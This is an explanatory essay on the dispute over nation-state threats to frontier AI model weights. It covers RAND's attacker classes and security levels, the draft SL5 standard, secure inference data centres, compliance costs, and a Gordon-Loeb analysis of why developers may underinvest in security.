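# Security compliance costs and the dispute over nation-state threats to AI model weights

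## What does it mean to dispute a state-level threat model?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by running very large amounts of data through thousands of processors. The result is a file, terabytes in size for the largest models, and anyone who copies it can run the model. Bills from California's SB 1047 (2024) to the federal FRONTIER Act (2026) contain provisions on the security of weights held by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

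Much of the argument over those provisions is about who the attacker is. A foreign intelligence service has far more money, staff, time and legal power than a criminal gang, and defending against one is expensive and slows research. The companies that would pay for that defence therefore have a possible reason to argue that the danger from states is overstated, unstoppable or someone else's responsibility. It is unclear how strong that reason is or how much of what the companies have said and done it explains, and having a motive to hold a view does not make the view false. The other side has motives too. Irregular, a company that sells AI security, would gain from higher standards, and its chief executive co-wrote the study by the research organisation RAND that introduced most of the debate's vocabulary, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

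### Why a state might want the weights

RAND's 2024 study, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, explains why a thief would target a developer's weights first. The weights are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into training. Published estimates put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that cost but still needs processors to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). He also needs to know the model's architecture, which he may be able to work out from the weights. Both models are old now, but theft is still worthwhile because running a model costs far less than making one.

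A state would get more out of stolen weights than a criminal would. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas a stolen training technique helps only a thief who has the processors and engineers to apply it. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says the victim's country could lose years of technological advantage. It adds that many safeguards against misuse are built into the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

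Model weights may also be becoming more valuable to steal. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) consider a developer close to automating AI research. They argue that at that stage a model is worth more doing research inside the company than serving customers, and that a rival state has strong reasons to acquire it or to stop others from having it. The case for guarding weights against states depends more on this forecast than on the value of any model now on sale.

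### What a threat model is

A threat model describes the attackers a defence must withstand, what they want and what they can do. Thiergart and colleagues wrote a full example, in which the attacker is the top-priority operation of one of the world's most capable cyber institutions. It targets the weights, the research and software behind them, the data that go into the model and the model's outputs. The attacker may want to steal these, corrupt them or make them unavailable, and may work through employees, suppliers, break-ins, computer networks, the electrical and other signals that equipment leaks, or inputs that trick the model.

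Every threat model leaves out some attackers. A bicycle shop that buys locks to stop thieves and makes no plans for an army isn't denying that armies exist. RAND remarks that discussions of commercial companies seldom mention high-priority operations by nation-states, and argues that AI developers should consider them because the consequences of a theft may affect national security. So an ordinary business needs no special reason to leave states out of its threat model. People disagree partly about whether a frontier developer is still an ordinary business in this respect.

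### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. With their help, it sorted attacks into five classes by "operational capacity", numbered OC1 to OC5. It listed 38 ways to reach the weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing them, exploiting weaknesses peculiar to AI systems, tapping data or networks that are hard to reach, entering buildings, corrupting suppliers, and using people through bribery, blackmail or planted job candidates. The methods range from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-in and military takeover. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

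| Attacker class | Means behind one operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person of limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders |
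| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard operations of this kind |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these |

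SL4 and SL5 are both meant to stop states, but they differ in how high a priority the state gives the operation. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Because the classes describe operations, the same government may rank low when it uses a standard attack on thousands of firms and at the top when it wants one particular file. "Secure against states" can therefore mean quite different things. RAND also describes SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to succeed against their attackers, but claimed only that SL5 could plausibly do so, and judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach it.

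The choice of attacker largely determines the defences a developer needs. The experts scored how feasible each of the 38 methods is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then assigned the defences against each method to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. The scores can differ widely between classes. In its press release for the study, RAND (2024) said an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a weakness in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable state more than 80 percent. Eight of the 38 methods score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher only for OC4 or OC5. Under this scheme, a developer must defend against those eight only if its threat model includes states. Including states also requires more redundancy, since RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3,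 four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Cost and effort rise steeply with the security level, so the wording of a policy's threat model can determine whether a company has to rebuild its data centres.

RAND's security levels describe roughly what it would take to stop a given attacker, but someone else, whether the company or a legislature, has to decide which attacker to defend against. RAND offered the levels as guidelines and said that they should not serve as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. Current security seems to fall short just where the scale begins to include states. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report.

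### Five positions

A developer commenting on a bill that would require it to protect its weights against a foreign intelligence service could raise at least five objections. People often lump these together under a phrase such as "playing down the threat", but they are different claims and need different evidence.

An AI company might write that in five years of monitoring its networks it has caught criminals and bored students but never a foreign service, so it is paying to guard against a danger that does not exist. This amounts to claiming that states are not trying to steal model weights, which evidence of attempts would refute. A lack of such evidence is weaker support for the claim than it seems, because most intrusions by advanced persistent threats (skilled, patient and usually state-backed hacking groups) go on for years before anyone notices. Several national security experts also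 told RAND that the great majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The developer might also grant that spies are at work but argue that a theft would do little harm, since competitors will match the model within six months and anyone can already download something nearly as good. This is plainly true of some models. RAND itself left out any model whose developer has published the weights, because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a Stanford brief that called the evidence of open models' marginal risk, the danger they add to what already exists, "quite limited". The brief pointed to Meta's Llama 2, a model released for download. It does not follow that a rival state would gain little from a secret copy of the best closed model, which it could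 not otherwise obtain.

A threat requires both someone who will attack and something that will be lost, so a developer that disputes either one is denying the threat. A developer can also accept the threat in full but dispute the duty that the bill would impose on it.

A developer may argue that it cannot prevent theft by an agency with a thousand specialists and a billion dollars, and that money for security would be better spent on research. Some of RAND's experts thought much the same, and held that no system could ever be a serious hurdle to an OC5 operation. Others considered the SL3 measures enough against every attacker, which shows how unsettled expert opinion is at the top of the scale. The developer's argument is weak because it generalizes from the hardest case to all cases. Even if nothing stops a state's top priority of the decade, SL4 may still stop most of its routine operations.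 The claim that theft cannot be prevented may also hold only for now, since the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The developer could instead argue that stopping foreign spies is the government's job, just as nobody expects a grocery chain to run its own air defences. Advocates of strong security concede a good part of this. RAND expected that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without the state. But needing the government's help does not make the whole task the government's job. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Brianna Rosen, a former official of the White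 House National Security Council, wants the government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. In the same article, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The two demands are compatible, and a developer that quotes only Rosen leaves out the demand on companies.

Lastly, the developer might dispute none of this and only propose amending the bill to require reasonable protection against criminals and insiders. This is scoping out, or leaving states out of the standard. A developer may do it without argument, by omitting states from a list of attackers. One real case is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a voluntary policy that ties safeguards to what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)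 reproduces a passage listing the attackers covered by the company's ASL-3 security standard. The list includes only those state-sponsored programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", so the standard does not cover a state that prepares a new attack against Anthropic in particular. But Anthropic also said in the policy that it expected to need a higher standard that would protect against theft by states, so it was not denying the threat. Scoping out is easy to spot where developers have to publish or file their threat models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to specify the attackers their security is meant to stop, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains.

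Real statements do not always fit just one of the five. A common objection is that protection against states costs more than it is worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues encountered it among the experts they consulted about protecting research techniques, which are harder to secure than weights. The experts disagreed over whether the need for security justified the cost of the strictest measures in a given organisation, but neither side generally denied that the need or the cost was real. When a company makes this objection to a bill, it belongs with scoping out, because the company wants a standard that does not require protection against states. If the company's reason is that a stolen model would be worth little to the thief, the objection belongs with the claim of little harm.

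Other objections concern the law rather than the attacker. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, attributes to developers and their lobbyists the view that onerous rules are unnecessary because firms already have strong incentives to act responsibly. Arnold thinks this is badly wrong. But someone who holds this view may fully accept the warnings about foreign espionage and intend to pay for the defences anyway, so opposing a bill on that ground is not evidence that they think the threat is small. People at the same company may also take different positions. Thiergart and colleagues thank security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic, among other contributors, for help with a draft standard for defending against the most capable states. The acknowledgment does not mean that these executives endorse the draft, much less that their employers' lobbyists share its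 threat model.

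## What does it cost to defend model weights against a state?

The compliance cost of defending model weights includes equipment, buildings, and the hiring of guards, investigators and security engineers. It also includes lost productivity, because researchers have to wait for approvals and give up tools they are used to. The published work describes the security measures in great detail but contains little about their price, so anyone judging the cost has to start from the measures.

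RAND's security levels are cumulative, and some developers may have to start near the lowest. SL2 already requires developers to keep weights on servers and off local devices, but Thiergart, the draft SL5 standard's lead author, said in the talk *Security* that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

### SL3: fewer copies, fewer people

SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND would have the developer keep all copies of the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines used for nothing else. Researchers could no longer open the file and would instead send requests through a narrow software interface that runs the model for them but makes it hard to copy. More than one person would have to approve sensitive operations.

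The other SL3 measures mainly cost salaries and fees. Staff monitor sensitive operations manually, in addition to automatic alarms. Guards sweep the premises for intruders and planted devices. An elite outside team, with substantial funding and access to the design and code, tries to break in. The developer also runs a programme to detect disloyal employees. It requires its suppliers, including those that provide air conditioners, to meet the same security standard it does.

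RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts the number drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The answer greatly affects cost, because a company with several hundred researchers would be taking away access that most of them now use. RAND thought well-designed interfaces could remove much of the conflict between security and research, because a researcher who can run experiments on a model seldom needs to copy it.

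### SL4: safeguards in hardware

Under RAND's SL4, the first level meant to stop states, a developer can no longer rely on software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points, because a state may know of flaws that the developer does not. The developer therefore has to build its main safeguards into hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres.

One such safeguard is confidential computing, in which a processor handles data inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine cannot read. As Irregular explains, the sealed area can also prove to an outsider which code it is running. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next strategic step for weight security, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

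SL4 also requires a security team with people who have dealt with intelligence agencies and can find software flaws nobody has reported. The team needs the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want. The developer occasionally tests its employees' integrity and vets investors and others in positions of influence. Some operations have to wait for a review. RAND says that SL4 requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it.

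RAND's experts argued most heatedly about a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are much larger than a model's answers, so a slow enough connection can carry the answers but would make stealing the weights take years. Some experts thought developers could impose such a limit without much harm to legitimate use, while others called it ineffective and very harmful. Thiergart and colleagues include the same limit at SL5 as a last barrier, which should hold even if an intruder has got past every other defence unnoticed.

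A rough calculation suggests why informed people could disagree. Suppose a model is two terabytes, a token of text takes up four bytes, and each conversation produces 50 tokens a second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Shortest time to copy out the model | Conversations the link can carry at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes | 5 million |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5,000 |
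| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 50 |

A small research group could work within the lowest limit, but not a consumer service with millions of users. The theft times are also somewhat optimistic for the defender, since a thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need only about 1.6 years at the lowest limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to make a tight limit easier to work within, such as deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out an answer, or sending summaries instead of full results.

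### SL5: complete isolation

At SL5, RAND would have the developer keep the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no outside connection. Nobody could enter the room without supervision, and even people with approved access could not carry out large amounts of data. The developer would need protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive classified information. It would make its own software and hardware or buy them only from extremely reliable suppliers. It would give its executives and other key staff personal protection.

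Some SL5 measures carry risks of their own. RAND rules out any backup method for recovering encryption keys, so a developer that lost its keys could lose access to its own model. Security also takes precedence over keeping the service running, so engineers are not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to diagnose a critical production fault.

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It didn't think off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Several of the measures it listed did not exist yet, although it had left out any that depended on new research or whose feasibility was unknown. RAND expected a developer to need help from national security agencies, but someone also had to design and build the missing equipment.

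### The SL5 standard

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is a first attempt to turn SL5 into specifications. It is an overlay on a large catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, so it lists what a developer must do beyond the usual entries. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

The draft describes an isolated network that may span several sites. It contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas for the systems that work directly with the weights. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff must carry data on encrypted disks when a transfer is too large for the outgoing limit.

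Suppose a researcher wants to find out which parts of a model become active when it lies. This kind of work requires direct access to the weights, so she has to do it inside an enclave, where the draft prohibits interactive coding. She cannot type a command, look at the result and try another, which is how a lot of exploratory research gets done. She has to write her program elsewhere, submit it for testing and wait for a cryptographic signature before she can run it. If the result suggests a small change, she has to repeat every step.

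To save time, the draft lets experiments that don't touch the weights run in the wider isolated network under looser rules, which allow programs that no human has fully reviewed. Thiergart and colleagues had in mind automated research, in which a protected model writes the experiments and weaker systems run them. Many experiments would avoid the slowest checks, but this wouldn't help researchers who need to look inside the model.

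Her workplace would also change, because the draft adapts US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. Such a room has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, normally no windows, and sound insulation against eavesdropping. Staff enter through two interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones, which rules out video calls. Metal shielding keeps the equipment's radio emissions from leaking out. Racks that hold protected models need a further 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

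The draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times and a continuous escort for anyone without the highest internal clearance, including suppliers. It leaves staffing to the developer. Keeping two people in one room for all 168 hours of the week takes more than eight full-time employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness. A developer with several such rooms would need that many for each.

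The draft's vetting rules sort all positions into five sensitivity levels. Every employee fills in a background disclosure modelled on the form for US security clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest level and every 13 months for the highest. People at higher levels report foreign contacts and travel and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the top also accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. These rules could make it harder to recruit AI researchers, who can usually find work elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues also list unsolved problems, including how to screen people who are not US citizens and whether the law in California and Illinois allows the monitoring they want.

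The draft requires processors that can block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt the data passing between them and resist physical tampering. A developer cannot simply pay more to get such chips sooner, because manufacturers have to include these features before they finalise a chip's design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of the features but still depend on the host's main processor for others, and commercial chipmakers generally leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

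The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to work under all these rules now. A developer that followed this plan would pay for buildings and chip development early, but would lose most of the research speed only if it switched. The plan is therefore less burdensome than it first looks, though the early spending is wasted if the developer never needs SL5.

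### RAND's data centre and the national sprint

RAND has revised its 2024 judgement, at least for inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a strategy for data centers that meet SL5 and do only inference. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction. For the most important components, it relies on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a component does what its specification requires. RAND says that the technology already exists and that builders could start today.

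RAND recommends this design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for ordinary AI services. The building would have limited connectivity and restricted physical access, and its software would not change. RAND calls for detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so the claim that such a building is feasible rests on engineering analysis, and a prototype could still reveal problems.

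In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation from March, Comer and Young (2026) show how engineers arrive at such a design. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed each step in operating a data centre, and removed every step and feature they could do without. The result was a custom-built facility with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". If that is right, a developer cannot expect to reach SL5 by steadily improving its existing data centres.

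Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government should pay for much of this work. The essay, published by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes a two-to-three-year programme under the White House, covering software, chips, staff vetting, buildings and shared services such as counterintelligence. The National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers cannot copy.

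The IFP essay proposes three stages for building SL5 data centres. Government departments would first study whether such a data centre is feasible and whether they could convert an existing site. They would then build small pilots for inference, which could also house a model in an emergency if it turned out, after training, to need protection. Full-scale facilities would come last. The government would own them and run them in partnership with industry, much as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

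### Why inference is easier to isolate than research

Both RAND and IFP start with inference and leave training for later. A trained model no longer changes, so its operator can choose one set of programs, have experts check them thoroughly and then forbid changes. The inputs and outputs are mostly text, which takes up little space, so a tight limit on outgoing data does little harm. Inference also requires few people in the building.

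Research has none of these advantages. Researchers change their code all the time, and any change can introduce an error or sabotage. Training also uses enormous amounts of outside data, in which an attacker can hide material that corrupts the model. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all such data in a separate area until it passes an automatic check, with people reviewing what the check flags, but they admit that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

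Training across several sites is harder still. Machines that train a model together have to exchange gradients, the adjustments that each training step makes to the weights. A full set of gradients is about as large as the weights themselves, so a connection slow enough to prevent theft is also too slow for training. At 10 kilobytes a second, a single exchange for the two-terabyte model would take more than six years. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying the gradients between sites on disks once a day, but call this speculative and accept that their rules may make such training impossible. A developer that had planned to train across several data centres might have to build one very large one instead.

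Inference is easy to isolate only when its users can accept the restrictions. A government office that submits documents and collects the answers an hour later could use RAND's data centre, but a company that sells a chatbot to the public needs a service that is always online. A secure building for inference also doesn't protect a model during training, when a spy could copy the weights from the laboratory before they are moved.

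### What the published estimates say

The IFP essay gives the most concrete figure, saying that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". It does not show a calculation, specify the size of the facilities or list what the money would buy. The figure appears to cover whole data centres, including processors and power supplies that the owner would need even without protection against spies, so the extra cost of security could be far smaller. The essay also proposes that the government should own the buildings, in which case developers would avoid much of the cost.

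Even taken at face value, a one-off outlay of $30 billion is modest compared with what the industry already spends. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, puts the planned investment of US data centre operators at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, most of it for AI. At $300 billion a year, the outlay would equal a tenth of one year's spending. IAPS also argues that including security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only way to have them. Operators are building very fast, so each year of delay adds to the number of data centres that would later have to be converted or replaced.

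Other studies compare costs without giving figures. RAND's study ranks its security levels by cost and effort, and adds that some SL5 work may take years. It draws on interviews with experts, whose estimates of the cost of the strictest measures varied widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about protecting research techniques. Their first two levels impose a minimal burden, and a company could probably adopt the third and remain recognisable, but the top two would restrict researchers' travel and communication and change how the organisation works. They expect protecting techniques to cause more friction than protecting weights, because the know-how is in people's heads and conversations. A developer could avoid much of that friction by guarding its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2.

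Another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), looks at the cost of making security a legal duty. The researchers examined seven US security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed experts from government and industry, and compared four ways to govern AI security. They rated mandatory government standards best for protection against states but worst for the burden on industry. Under such standards, companies would face audits, inspections, quarterly risk reports and government break-in tests in addition to the security measures themselves. The researchers also warn that overly strict requirements could keep small firms out of the market. Their ratings run from low to high and reflect their own judgement, so they rank the options but don't show whether the most expensive one would cost a company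 1 percent of its budget or 20 percent.

Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the defender's spending, staffing or lost research time. The $1 billion in their draft is the attacker's budget, and it does not set even a minimum for the defender's spending. A defender might stop a very expensive attack with a cheap measure, or spend heavily and still be vulnerable.

The cost is hard to estimate partly because there has been no settled standard to price. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most commonly used standards were not written with AI training in mind. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) looks for gaps in AI data centre security and offers only basic recommendations. A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists one talk on the SL5 overlay and another on a RAND standard for SL3. Once such documents are final,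 a contractor could price the walls, guards and equipment. Lost research time would remain hard to estimate until a developer had worked under the rules and measured how much was lost.

### Security and other work in 2026

Two events from 2026 show AI companies giving up other work for security. In August, OpenAI paused any internal work on its unreleased model Astra that did not meet its strengthened security requirements. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of capability. OpenAI was therefore concerned partly about what the model itself could do, so theft by a foreign state can explain only part of the pause.

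Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This too covered much more than defending against spies, since reliability means keeping the service running and privacy concerns customers' data. At an assumed $500,000 per engineer per year, the group would cost $75 million a year, and only some of that would go towards protecting weights. The company also gives up whatever those engineers would otherwise have built.

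Neither case shows how much it costs to defend against states, but both show that a leading developer will stop or redirect valuable work when it considers the reason good enough. That is evidence against any claim that competition makes such sacrifices impossible. However, a pause that a company chooses and can end at any time is easier to accept than a permanent legal duty.

### What a delay is worth

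How much slower research matters depends on how far ahead a developer is. Suppose security measures slow its research by 10 percent for a year. It would complete 10.8 months' worth of work in twelve months, putting it 1.2 months behind schedule. If it began with a four-month lead and its closest rival kept up its usual speed, it would lose 30 percent of that lead. A second year under the same measures would bring the loss to 2.4 months, or 60 percent. A slowdown of one third would erase the lead in a single year.

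The 10 percent is an assumption, and the real figure could be higher or lower. Researchers who spend a tenth of their time on security procedures do not necessarily produce a tenth less, because they may have been waiting for processors anyway. But a rule that stops a developer from training across several sites could delay a new model by much more than 10 percent. If a law slows all American developers equally, none of them loses ground to another, but they all lose ground to foreign companies and to any developer the law exempts.

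A theft would also erase the developer's lead all at once. If the measures were certain to prevent theft and the developer cared only about staying ahead of the state that might rob it, it would be giving up 1.2 months for certain to avoid a possible loss of four. That is worthwhile if the chance of theft that year is above 30 percent. The true threshold depends on how much the measures reduce the risk and how much harm a theft would do beyond the lost lead. A company that worries more about a domestic competitor than about a foreign government will rate that harm lower than its own government would.

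## Why might a company gain by disputing the attacker?

A theft of model weights would probably do less harm to the company that trained them than to society as a whole. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore want less protection than its government does, and it benefits if it persuades the government that less is enough. One way is to argue that the attacker is weaker or less interested than people fear.

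### How much security a company would buy for itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect one body of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Their model has become a standard starting point in the economics of security. It uses four quantities:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security.
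- L, the potential loss, is the damage a breach would do to the firm multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one.
- z is the extra money the firm spends on security.
- S(z,v), the breach probability, is the chance that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent z.

A firm that spends nothing expects to lose vL. If it spends z, it expects to lose S(z,v)L in addition to the z it spent. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar makes the information safer, but by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum makes it perfectly safe. The firm should stop spending when one more dollar would prevent only one more dollar of expected loss.

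The exact amount depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. One simple formula is S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. The firm's total expected cost is then vL/(az + 1) + z. Setting the derivative with respect to z equal to zero gives avL/(az + 1)² = 1, so az + 1 must equal the square root of avL. The best amount to spend is therefore

z* = (√(avL) − 1)/a

provided that avL is greater than 1. If it is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing.

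Under this formula, the firm should never spend more than a quarter of its expected loss. The limit is about 37 percent for the two broad families of formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied. A sensible company therefore leaves some risk in place, so showing that a developer could have bought more security doesn't by itself show that the developer was careless.

The formula also contains v and L only as a product, so cutting the estimate of either one by three quarters has the same effect on the right level of spending. A company could argue that foreign spies are less skilled than people think, which would lower a regulator's estimate of v if the regulator agreed. It could also argue that spies seldom try or that a theft would do little harm, either of which would lower the estimate of L.

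### Losses that fall on other people

Gordon and Loeb counted only the firm's own losses. In 2015 they extended the model, with Lucyshyn and Zhou, to include the losses a breach imposes on others, which economists call externalities. The formula stays the same, but L becomes the loss to society, and the best amount to spend goes up. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that, because of such losses, private firms may rationally invest less in cybersecurity than would be best for society. The managers of such a firm need not be foolish or badly informed.

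If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, the developer still has its own copy and can go on selling access to it. The theft could cause large losses through a lost national lead or misuse of the model, but these would fall mostly on other people, few of whom could make the developer compensate them.

Courts could make some developers pay for the harm that a theft causes to others. In *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, Farrow and Szanton (2016) extended both versions of the Gordon-Loeb model and used legal cases to estimate how large these external losses are and how far the law makes firms bear them. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm from a theft would have as much reason to prevent it as society does. But it is hard to see how a court would value a lost military advantage, or establish which stolen model had helped a foreign laboratory.

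### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company's weights have a vulnerability v of 0.2, so one serious attempt in five would succeed, and that a is 0.01. All sums are in millions of dollars a year. The company's own potential loss is 5,000, and society's, including the company's, is 50,000. These numbers are invented.

For the company, avL is 10, so it would choose to spend about 216. For society, avL is 100, and the best amount to spend is 900. A regulator that knew this would require the company to spend 900.

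Suppose the company persuades the regulator that the foreign service is less capable than feared and that v is only 0.05. The regulator recalculates avL as 25 and asks for 400. The outcome then depends on whether the company was right.

| | Company spends 900 | Company spends 400 |
|---|---|---|
| **If v is really 0.2** | | |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 2% | 4% |
| Company's expected loss | 100 | 200 |
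| Company's total cost | 1,000 | 600 |
| Society's total cost | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| **If v is really 0.05** | | |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.5% | 1% |
| Company's expected loss | 25 | 50 |
| Company's total cost | 925 | 450 |
| Society's total cost | 1,150 | 900 |

If v is really 0.2, the company saves 500 in spending and bears 100 more in expected loss, so it gains 400. Everyone else's expected loss rises by 900, leaving society 500 worse off. If v is really 0.05, the company was right and gains 475. Society also gains 250, because the stricter rule would have wasted money.

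The company gains in both cases, so it has a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true. The regulator therefore learns very little from the claim itself and has to look at the company's evidence. If these were the only two possibilities, the regulator should prefer 900 to 400 whenever it thought the stronger attacker was more than one-third likely.

A company can dispute the attacker without anyone lying. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to determine the probability of an attack or of its success. If one respectable expert estimates 0.05 and another 0.2, an executive can sincerely find the lower estimate more convincing, and may find it easier to believe because acting on the higher one would cost more.

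### When protection is expensive from the start

The formula assumes that a firm can buy security a dollar at a time, but a developer defending against a state may need a shielded building or new chips before it gets any benefit. In the example, spending 216 lowers the company's total expected cost from 1,000 to about 532, a net saving of 468. If the company first had to pay 500 for a building, it would do better to buy nothing. The building would still be worthwhile for society, which gains 8,100 from spending 900. Large fixed costs can therefore lead a company that would have bought too little protection against states to buy none.

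The claim that states are unstoppable can also lower the company's costs. Gordon and Loeb examined a second family of formulas, S = v^(az + 1), in which information becomes extremely expensive to protect when an attack on it is almost certain to succeed. They give the example of a company trying to sell one of its business units. So many employees and business contacts may know about the plan that keeping it secret isn't worth the money. With v at 0.99 and the other invented numbers unchanged, the developer does best to spend nothing.

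That conclusion holds only for the company's budget. If the same formula uses society's potential loss of 50,000, the best amount to spend is nearly 16,000, because a loss that large justifies even very expensive protection. A company might therefore be telling the truth when it says that stopping a state attacker makes no business sense, but a government might still be right to want it done.

These calculations show the direction of the incentive better than its size. Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses, and the theft of a very capable model could involve both. They also assumed a firm that cares only about average results, not risk. A government that gives disasters more weight than a simple average does would want to spend more than the formula gives, which would widen the gap between its preferred spending and the company's.

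### Reasons for a company to want strict security

The weights may be the most valuable thing a frontier developer owns, which considerably weakens its motive to dispute the attacker. Suppose the company would bear 40,000 of the 50,000 in potential losses. It would then spend about 794 on security even without a law. If the regulator lowered the minimum from 900 to 400, the company would still spend 794 and gain only about 11, which is hardly enough to justify a lobbying campaign. The size of the motive depends mainly on how much of the damage the company would bear, and there is no good published estimate of that share.

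A developer's losses from stolen model weights probably depend on who steals them. A competitor could use the weights to sell the same service at a lower price and take the developer's customers, while a foreign intelligence agency that used them to plan cyberattacks would take none. If the agency passed the weights to a company in its own country, the developer might lose sales abroad, though perhaps few at home, where the courts could block a product built on stolen weights. A developer could therefore care a great deal about theft in general and still care less than its government does about theft by states.

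Customers can give a developer a further reason to invest in security. If a bank or a government department refuses to buy from a developer with poor security, part of the loss that would otherwise fall on others becomes lost revenue for the developer. But customers cannot easily inspect a developer's defences, and they care mostly about their own data and whether the service works. Stolen weights need not affect either. Pressure from customers is therefore likely to improve protection for their data sooner than protection for weights, unless the customer is a government that worries about both.

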